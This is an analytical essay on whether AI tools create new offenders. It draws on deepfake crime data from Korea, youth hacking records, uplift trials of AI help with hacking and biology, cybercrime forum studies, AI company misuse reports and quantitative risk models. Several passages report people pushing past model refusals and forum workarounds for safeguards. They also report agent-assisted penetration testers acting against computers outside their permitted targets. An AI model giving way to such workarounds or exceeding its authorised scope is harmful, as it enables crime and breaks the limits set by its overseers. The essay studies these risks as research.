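Asking people directly whether they have made deepfakes would avoid the bias of arrest records. South Korea's education ministry surveyed 2,145 pupils in November 2024, but the published results cover only victims, witnesses and opinions, not makers. In the survey, 2.8 percent of pupils said somebody had made a deepfake of them. At that rate, there would be 28,000 victims per million pupils, whereas police received about 1,090 reports nationwide, covering all ages, in nearly eleven months. Some pupils may have been mistaken or describing older incidents, but police suspects are clearly a small and probably unusual sample of offenders.

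Survey figures need the same care as police figures. The summary of 백 and 박's report says that 40.8 percent of young people had experienced digital sex crime as victims, offenders or both, but according to a later footnote, the figure covers all online abuse, including insults and stalking. Almost half of the 40.8 percent admitted offending, so anyone relying on the summary would conclude that nearly a fifth of young people were sex offenders.

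Seized customer lists can identify buyers whose victims never recognised them. The seller's 112 buyers were found because they had paid him. Researchers could learn more about the market for deepfakes from these buyers' ages, occupations and criminal records than from another hundred cases reported by schools. However, one seller's customers may be unusual, and a customer list can't include people who make their own images.

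Researchers could also survey victims about who made the image and how old that person was. This would capture offenders whom victims know but never reported, but it would leave out strangers, so it would work best for comparing classmates with former partners or colleagues.

### Sex, motive and ties to the victim

Judgments contain details that the police totals lack. In 한민경's (2024) study of 124 judgments, which 백 and 박 also describe, all 129 defendants were men and all but one of the victims were women. The seller's 112 buyers were also all men. These sources show no sign that easier tools have brought in many women, although none of them gives a trend.

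조혜민 found that the victim was an acquaintance of the offender, such as a former classmate, in 40.3 percent of cases, a celebrity in 25.8 percent and a current or former partner in 6.9 percent. Acquaintances are probably overrepresented, because a victim who recognises the source photograph can often guess who had it. An actress whose face appears in thousands of videos is much less likely to identify any of the people who made them.

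Many of these offenders needed little technical skill. In 22.6 percent of 조혜민's cases, the offender asked someone else to make the image. Offenders used a phone app in another 13.8 percent, Photoshop in 8.8 percent and a Telegram bot in 1.3 percent. 한민경 found that crude composites were more common than sophisticated deepfakes. A teenager in these records is therefore not necessarily an entrant, because he might have made a crude composite or asked someone else to make the image before AI tools improved.

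Pupils in the ministry's survey thought that people made deepfakes as a prank (54.8 percent), out of sexual curiosity (49.3 percent) or because they expected to get away with it (44.1 percent). Only 20.4 percent mentioned money. These are guesses about other people's motives, but *As deepfake sex crimes surge, Korea's response struggles to keep pace* in The Korea Times quotes a Seoul police investigator who similarly said that many young suspects treated the images as entertainment to share with friends. If this is right, the threshold model's assumption about motive matters a great deal, because people with such a weak motive might use an app that takes a minute but wouldn't spend weeks learning to edit photographs.

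Offenders may still work together, even though one person can now make an image without help. 한민경 found that strangers often divided the work, with one person asking for an image and another making it. Police caught 15 men over deepfakes of 17 students at Inha University. By contrast, The Star describes a 15-year-old who made and distributed 590 videos of celebrities and ran three Telegram channels with more than 800 users. If all the users were counted as offenders for watching, his case would add one maker and several hundred viewers to the total. Now that viewing is a crime, a rise in the number of offenders could consist mostly of viewers.

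### Young hackers before AI

Computer crime needs a separate baseline because its offenders were young long before chatbots. *不正アクセス行為者の実態* (2024), a bulletin from the Aichi police, reports that people in their teens and twenties made up 68 percent of suspects in Japanese cases of unauthorised access to computers or accounts in 2023. In 55 percent of the cases involving these young suspects, they exploited passwords that victims had chosen or handled poorly, and most of the accounts were on social media. Guessing a friend's password is not technically difficult, so the typical young offender in these records had never faced a high skill barrier.

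Japan's National Police Agency has since reported a rising trend in arrests of minors for unauthorised access (*令和７年における少年非行及び子供の性被害の状況について*, 2026). AI may have contributed, but so may more online accounts or more attention from police. The number of minors arrested for ordinary crimes also rose for the fourth year in a row, and chatbots are unlikely to be the reason.

Britain's National Crime Agency said in 2015 that the average age of suspects in its cybercrime investigations was 17, down from 24 a year earlier. Such a large drop in one year probably reflects the cases the agency chose more than any change among offenders. The agency's *Pathways into Cyber Crime* (2017), based on interviews with offenders and people close to offending, described a common path from websites for cheating at video games to hacking forums. Interviewees often cared more about solving a challenge and impressing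 their peers than about money. AI could shorten that path by replacing forums as a source of instruction, though it might also remove some of the company that kept people interested.

### Novices who used AI

A few cases come close to the popular idea of a new offender who relies on AI. In May 2024, Tokyo police arrested a 25-year-old man with no background in information technology who had used chatbots to help write a malicious program. He said he had wanted to make money from ransomware. There were no known victims, and he received a suspended sentence.

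In February 2025, Japanese police announced the arrest of three boys aged 14 to 16 who had broken into customers' accounts at Rakuten Mobile, a phone company, and fraudulently obtained more than 100 phone lines. They had used ChatGPT to help with their program, but they also relied on a large supply of stolen passwords they had bought. That December, Tokyo police arrested a 17-year-old over an attack on an internet café chain that exposed the data of about seven million customers. He had also used ChatGPT, but he had been teaching himself programming since primary school and had won a prize in a cybersecurity contest.

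In these three cases, the person with the most training did the most damage, and the person with the least did no known damage. Three cases are far too few to establish a pattern, but they show that a young offender who uses AI isn't necessarily a novice. The teenagers suspected of running KillSec may not be novices either.

AI companies can read what offenders ask their models to do. Anthropic's August 2025 threat intelligence report described a ransomware seller, apparently based in Britain, who charged $400 to $1,200 per package and seemed unable to build the harder parts without the company's model, Claude. An offender's requests are better evidence of dependence on AI than an arrest report, because they can show what the person couldn't do alone. But someone may ask for code to save time, and the company can't see what that person learned elsewhere. Companies also choose which cases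 to publish, and they have good reason to pick the striking ones.

A single well-documented case can prove that an untrained person committed a particular crime with AI's help, but it can't show how many others did so, or whether the same person would otherwise have bought a kit, used leaked code or given up. A growing list of cases doesn't establish that such crimes are increasing either, because police who start asking suspects about chatbots will find users who previously went unrecorded.

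Police could make such cases much more informative by recording the same details for every computer crime suspect, including those who didn't use AI. The most useful details would be technical training, earlier offences and what the suspect had tried before using AI. If the share of suspects without technical training rose from 10 to 30 percent over several years, with no change in which cases police pursued, that would be evidence that different kinds of people were offending. The evidence would be stronger if the rise was largest in crimes that used to require programming and absent in those that only require guessing a password.

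## From one person's gain to an estimate for a population

Individual cases can't show what a novice would have done without AI. A randomised trial addresses this by giving a tool to some people and withholding it from others like them. The difference in results is the uplift, a person's gain in success or speed from having the tool. But the organisers ask everyone to attempt the task, so they learn how many people could do it. The number of offenders (N) also depends on how many would try without being asked, and the harm depends on what those people do next.

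### Trials of AI help with hacking

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a large trial that RAND, an American research organisation, ran for Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). Between September 2025 and January 2026, RAND gave 157 people three chains of hacking tasks. Half could use leading AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the other half could not use AI.

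On the easiest chain, AI raised the share of novices who finished by 18 percentage points and the share of technical participants by 5. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI, and most of the estimated gains were statistically insignificant.

The novices' 18-point gain on the easiest chain is "insignificant" mostly because it was measured imprecisely. If half the participants were novices, about 40 of them had AI and 40 didn't, so the margin of error is roughly 20 points either way. The margin on the gap between novices and technical participants is even wider, and Aguirre and colleagues call the evidence that novices gained more "limited". The result for the harder chains is clearer, because AI can't have helped much if nearly everyone who had it failed.

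Novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. The researchers call this "onboarding" uplift and think AI gave people some mix of basic skills and motivation to continue. That could matter a lot for N, since many would-be offenders presumably give up at the start. But people who pass the first step only because of AI are probably weaker at the later ones. Suppose 20 of 100 novices pass the first step unaided and 10 of them finish. AI gets another 40 past the first step, but only 4 of those finish. AI has then tripled the number who pass the first step, from 20 to 60, but raised the number who finish by only 40 percent, from 10 to 14.

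Safeguards also affected the results. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40 percent of those needed three or more follow-ups. Someone using a model with fewer safeguards might have gained more.

The bigger problem is that the trial tested models from 2025. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (June 2026), Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues reported running the same challenges with Claude Code, an agent that carries out commands itself instead of only giving advice. With models public by April 2026, it solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, whereas participants in the trial had been given eight hours. The prompts contained no meaningful hacking knowledge, and a person had to step in only when a process got stuck.

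This result largely reverses the practical conclusion of the first study, although it doesn't come from a second trial. The researchers ran the agent themselves, so they didn't measure how many novices would install it, pick a target and persist. One model also built on progress that a different model had already made on the same system, and no defenders tried to stop either model. Still, 18 points is almost certainly too low an estimate of the gain from current tools on tasks like these.

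Results will keep going out of date quickly. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models could complete with 80 percent reliability, measured by how long they take a human expert, had been doubling every 4.7 months. Two later models did much better than that trend. Even at the February rate, the length would grow about tenfold in the 16 months from August 2025 to December 2026.

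A newer trial used an agent, but its participants were experienced. *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recruited 40 penetration testers, who attack networks with the owners' permission to find weaknesses, and matched them into 20 pairs by experience. One tester in each pair, chosen at random, used Claude Code running a DeepSeek model. Everyone had eight hours to attack an identical network.

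| | With AI | Without AI | Agent alone (one run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score for weaknesses found | 66 | 27 | 76 |
| Average number of weaknesses found | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Found a weakness inside the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 | No |
| Went outside the permitted targets | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 | Yes |

Because these people could already hack, the trial mainly concerns how often existing offenders might attack (f) and how much harm they might do. The last column is more relevant to N. A person who only started the agent would have outscored most of the unaided professionals, but wouldn't have got as deep into the network as the 13 who worked with it.

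The last row shows that testers with AI took 505 actions against computers they had no permission to touch, compared with 8 for the others. Four people accounted for 87 percent of the 505. On a real network, some of those actions could be crimes, so agents might add people to N who never meant to offend.

We don't yet know whether AI helps beginners or experts more. Hack The Box, a cybersecurity training company, compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that didn't in a three-day competition. According to IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026), experienced teams gained a lot and less-skilled teams did worse. But teams weren't randomly assigned to use agents, and the beginners who relied on them may have been the weakest to begin with. RAND's comparison is fairer but too imprecise to settle the question.

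### What forum members report

Cybercrime forums include people who actually offend, unlike trials, which involve volunteers. Hughes and colleagues searched a Cambridge University collection of more than 100 million posts for terms such as "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding" (getting AI to write a program from plain-language requests). The search found 97,895 threads started between November 2022 and December 10, 2025.

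Software sorted the threads by topic, and two researchers analysed 3,203 of them. They chose 600 at random, half from the whole collection and half from within topics, and an AI model picked the other 2,603 as related to vibe coding. One of the researchers also read more than 20,000 other discussions.

The researchers found that AI mostly helped people who could already program, and mostly with routine code and error checking. Beginners got little out of it compared with ready-made scripts. The researchers saw no significant evidence of beginners succeeding with chatbots sold for crime, despite the excitement about them. Ways around the safeguards of mainstream models became harder to find after 2024 and often stopped working within a week. AI had made more difference to spam websites, social media bots and romance scams, which offenders had largely automated already.

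The researchers reached these conclusions by reading threads rather than counting them. The AI model had labelled 106 threads, about 0.1 percent, as describing somebody who overcame a barrier. This figure is not a reliable measure of how rarely AI creates new offenders, because the researchers checked the model's specific labels, found that nearly all were wrong, and didn't use them.

A second sample starts on the same date, runs to July 10, 2026, and contains 175,290 threads. If the two samples covered the same forums in the same way, matching threads rose from about 2,600 a month to 11,000. Hughes and colleagues report that forum members began using Claude for coding in large numbers from January 2026, as legitimate programmers did. Most used it for the ordinary software that an illegal business needs. Beginners still complained that they couldn't get anything useful from it, and a new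 kind of post typically announced a finished project and then complained that it made no money. The people writing those posts evidently still faced obstacles other than programming skill.

The study covers only forums that are open to anyone, so it leaves out invitation-only groups and people who talk only in private. It probably also misses entrants who rely on an agent, just as forum counts miss people who make fake images with an app.

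Hughes and colleagues reply that if AI worked well for crime, a trade in AI tools and guides would have appeared on the forums. That is a sensible test for products like phishing kits, but a weaker one for general-purpose agents. They report that when members asked for AI-driven bots, others generally told them to use the mainstream product. Sellers have little to offer if an ordinary subscription is enough. The study is therefore good evidence that AI hadn't transformed the open forums by mid-2026, but it provides little evidence about offenders elsewhere.

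AI could also increase offending without teaching anyone anything. Many forum members feared losing their day jobs in IT, and the University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals* warns that such job losses could push them and others towards crime. In the threshold model, this would increase the number of motivated people but leave the skill barrier unchanged, so no uplift trial would detect it.

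### Reports from AI companies and police

Police and AI companies give a different account. Europol's *IOCTA 2026* (2026), the agency's assessment of online crime, describes criminals using AI tools to lower the barrier to entry and to run larger operations. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that technical skill no longer separates low-risk from high-risk actors, but that orchestration, or how well they get AI to link the parts of an attack, now does. The least skilled used about 16 attack techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, according to ITPro's *Anthropic warns AI is helping lower the bar for up-and-coming hackers*.

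Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) adds cases from December 2025 to August 2026. CyberScoop summarises them as showing that AI has removed the skill advantage state-sponsored hackers had over lone criminals. One case involved Chinese undergraduates who ran what the report calls an exploit foundry, though such students may be quite skilled.

Like individual cases, the 832 accounts can't show how many of these people would have offended without AI. Someone who tried 16 techniques also didn't necessarily succeed with them. Later counts of banned accounts may not be comparable, because Anthropic updated its detection after this study.

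The company's findings and the forum study could both be right. If a few hundred unskilled people worldwide were using an agent to carry out serious attacks, the company running it might well notice them, while a random sample of 600 forum threads would probably include none of their posts. These attackers could do a great deal of damage but would barely change the total number of cybercriminals.

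### Quantitative risk models

Another approach is to estimate everything that a trial leaves out. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, published in December 2025, a team led by the nonprofit SaferAI modelled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model has the same form:

**Annual harm = actors × attempts per actor × probability of success × damage per successful attack**

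This is the earlier identity for total harm, with N as actors and f as attempts, except that it splits the average harm per offence into the chance of success and the damage. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) estimate actors and attempts separately because AI might give more people a reason to attack and might also let each attacker work faster.

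The team first uses incident reports and other records to estimate every term for a world with little or no AI use. Experts then estimate how each term would change if AI could solve a particular task from a benchmark, a standard test of ability. For the probability of success, they break the attack into steps and estimate the chance of passing each one if the previous one succeeded. These chances multiply, like those for the steps that turn an offence into a statistic, so modest gains compound. Raising the chance at each of five steps from 50 to 60 percent makes the whole attack about two and a half times as likely to succeed.

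A Monte Carlo simulation combines the answers. It draws a random value for each term from the range an expert finds plausible, multiplies the values together, and repeats this many times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the total is.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI available in late 2025 raised the expected harm. No single term drove the increase across the scenarios, although attempts per actor was never the largest contributor. To compare the terms, the team used logarithms, which turn a product into a sum. Suppose AI doubles the number of actors, raises the probability of success by half and the damage by a fifth, and leaves attempts unchanged. Harm then rises 3.6-fold, and the actors' share of the increase is

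**log 2 ÷ log 3.6 = 54 percent**

with 32 percent from success and 14 percent from damage.

The finding that no term dominates is based on opinions, most of which came from a language model. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts. Nine agreed to take part, and they covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. For the other eight scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played five different experts. Where the team could compare the two, the model's probabilities were within 6 percent of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by up to 70 percent. The human experts also disagreed with each other far more about quantities than about probabilities. So these models are weakest on the number of offenders, which trials can't supply either.

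In two scenarios the expected harm fell with AI, partly because of how the method handles uncertainty. For quantities, the team used a distribution whose average is

**average = (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) ÷ 6**

Suppose the number of attackers without AI is between 100 and 3,000, with a best guess of 200 and an average of 650. With AI, the estimator gives a best guess of 250 but a narrow range of 150 to 350, so the average is 250. The average has dropped by more than 60 percent even though the best guess has risen by a quarter. The language model often gave ranges that were too narrow in this way.

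The models also assume that attackers have unrestricted access to AI and that defenders don't respond, both of which would tend to make the estimates too high. The researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. For now, the models are mainly useful for showing which assumptions people disagree about.

### A worked example

The next example uses RAND's 18-point gain, but all its other numbers are invented. A country has 10 million adults about as skilled as the trial's novices. One in 10,000 of them, or 1,000 people, would seriously try a certain kind of hacking in a given year. Without AI, 10 percent of those who try succeed, and with AI, 28 percent do.

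**Extra successful offenders = (people who try with AI × their success rate) − (people who try without AI × their success rate)**

If the same 1,000 people try in both cases, the number who succeed rises from 100 to 280. If each of the extra 180 carries out two successful attacks a year, and each attack does $10,000 of damage, the extra harm is $3.6 million a year. If failed attempts count as offences, N doesn't change, because 1,000 people offended either way.

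The table varies one number at a time and keeps the others at their central values.

| Unknown | Low | Central | High | Extra harm, low to high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who try | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | $0.4 million to $36 million |
| Gain in success rate | 5 points | 18 points | 30 points | $1 million to $6 million |
| Successful attacks per person | 1 | 2 | 4 | $1.8 million to $7.2 million |
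| Damage per attack | $4,000 | $10,000 | $25,000 | $1.4 million to $9 million |

The number of people who try is the largest source of uncertainty in the estimate. If the four unknowns are independent and each is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range on a logarithmic scale, this number accounts for about 71 percent of the variance in the logarithm of extra harm. The gain in success rate accounts for about 11 percent, so even a trial that measured it perfectly would leave most of the uncertainty.

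These shares depend on the invented ranges, but there is good reason to make the first range the widest. No list exists of people who might offend if a tool were better. Even with a list of people whom prosecutors had charged, researchers' estimates of how many people were exploiting prostitution in Italy differed 23-fold.

The estimate is more sensitive to how many people try than to how good the tools are. If an agent got all 1,000 people through the task, there would be 900 extra successful offenders, five times the original 180. Moving from the low to the high estimate of how many people try increases the number of extra offenders a hundredfold.

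An easier task may also attract more people. If 3,000 people try with AI, compared with 1,000 without it, 840 succeed instead of 100. That adds 740 successful offenders, about four times as many as the trial result alone would suggest. Trials don't measure this effect because their organisers decide how many people try.

On the other hand, people without AI have more options in real life than in a trial. They can buy a phishing kit, rent an attack or find a script on a forum. If 100 of the 180 would have succeeded that way, AI adds only 80. For offences with a well-developed market in tools, a trial that compares AI with no AI is therefore likely to overstate the number of entrants.

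As in the threshold example, faster work by existing offenders could easily add more harm than the newcomers do. If practised hackers already do $100 million of damage a year and AI lets them do 20 percent more, they add $20 million, over five times the harm from the 180 newcomers. The professionals in Yu and colleagues' trial more than doubled their average score, although a score isn't the same as damage.

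AI companies are probably in the best position to narrow down how many people attempt attacks, because they can count how many ask for help with one. They would have to separate serious attempts from curiosity and legitimate security work, and they couldn't count people who run a model on their own computers.

### Why catastrophic harm is different

Some researchers want to extend these estimates to attacks that could kill very many people, such as the release of an engineered virus. The threshold model gives some reason for concern because it predicts the largest multiples for crimes with the highest barriers. But the rates seen in common crimes may not apply to these attacks.

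Far fewer people want to commit mass murder than want to steal a car. Thefts of Kias and Hyundais rose more than sevenfold after videos showing how to steal them spread, but many teenagers like the idea of a free car and an audience. People with weak motives also make sexual deepfakes and rent denial-of-service attacks because it takes a minute and seems safe, but hardly anyone commits mass murder for such reasons.

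Other bottlenecks also remain. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered biology questions and did related coding on a computer. AI raised their accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent, which is about three and a half times as high. The paper reports that they were 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is apparently a ratio of odds.

The gain was much smaller in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 153 novices had eight weeks to complete tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Of those with AI, 5.2 percent completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those with only the internet. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, so AI seems to have helped novices make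 progress without helping more of them finish.

Only nine people completed the sequence, too few to show that AI made no difference. The interval for the ratio of completion rates between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have more than doubled the rate. Reliably detecting a rise from 5 to 10 percent would take around 430 people in each group. Pooling all the tasks gave a better estimate, a 1.4-fold gain, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62.

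The models were from mid-2025, and newer ones may well help more. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares studies of AI help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Two studies from 2024 found no significant uplift, while a later one reported a ratio of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4. The laboratory trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and nothing to fear from the police. It was harder in another, because a real attacker could take longer than eight weeks.

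A third difference is that rare events account for most of the expected harm, so past records are of little help. Murray and colleagues point out that the absence of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper limit on the risk, but the limit is loose. If some kind of attack has never succeeded in 50 years, its annual probability was probably below 6 percent, since at that rate there would have been a 95 percent chance of at least one success. But an annual probability of 0.06 percent also fits the record. If an attack would kill a million people, the expected toll is 60,000 deaths a year at the higher probability and 600 at the lower. The limit also applies only to the period before the tool whose effect we want to measure became available.

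Future records won't help much either. Suppose AI doubles the annual probability of an attack from 1 to 2 percent. The chance of no attack in the next ten years falls only from 90 to 82 percent, so a decade without one would be the most likely outcome in both cases. But if phishing or swatting doubled, there would at least be many more incidents to study.

For its risk models, the SaferAI team starts from the number of attackers before AI and asks experts how it would change. This doesn't work for an attack that no one of a given skill level has yet attempted, because any multiple of zero is zero. The team's example is unskilled hackers targeting a uranium processing plant. Experts would have to estimate the number of attackers directly, with no earlier cases to guide them. The team also acknowledges that asking experts for an average and a range may miss the most extreme outcomes, and suggests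 modelling those separately.

Luca Righetti and John Halstead instead start from an assumed gain in ability, according to Murray and colleagues. They ask, for instance, how much more likely an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would become if AI raised by 10 percentage points the share of science and engineering undergraduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza. An uplift trial could estimate that gain, but somebody would still have to estimate how many of those people would want to cause an epidemic.

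In another invented example, there are 10 million such students, so a 10-point rise makes a million more of them capable. If one in a million capable people would attempt an attack in a given year, that adds one attempt a year, but if the rate is one in 100 million, it adds one a century. The expected harm is a hundred times larger at the first rate, even though the trial result is the same. Surveys can't distinguish between these rates, since a handful of joke answers would swamp the true number, and there are too few past attackers to estimate either rate reliably.
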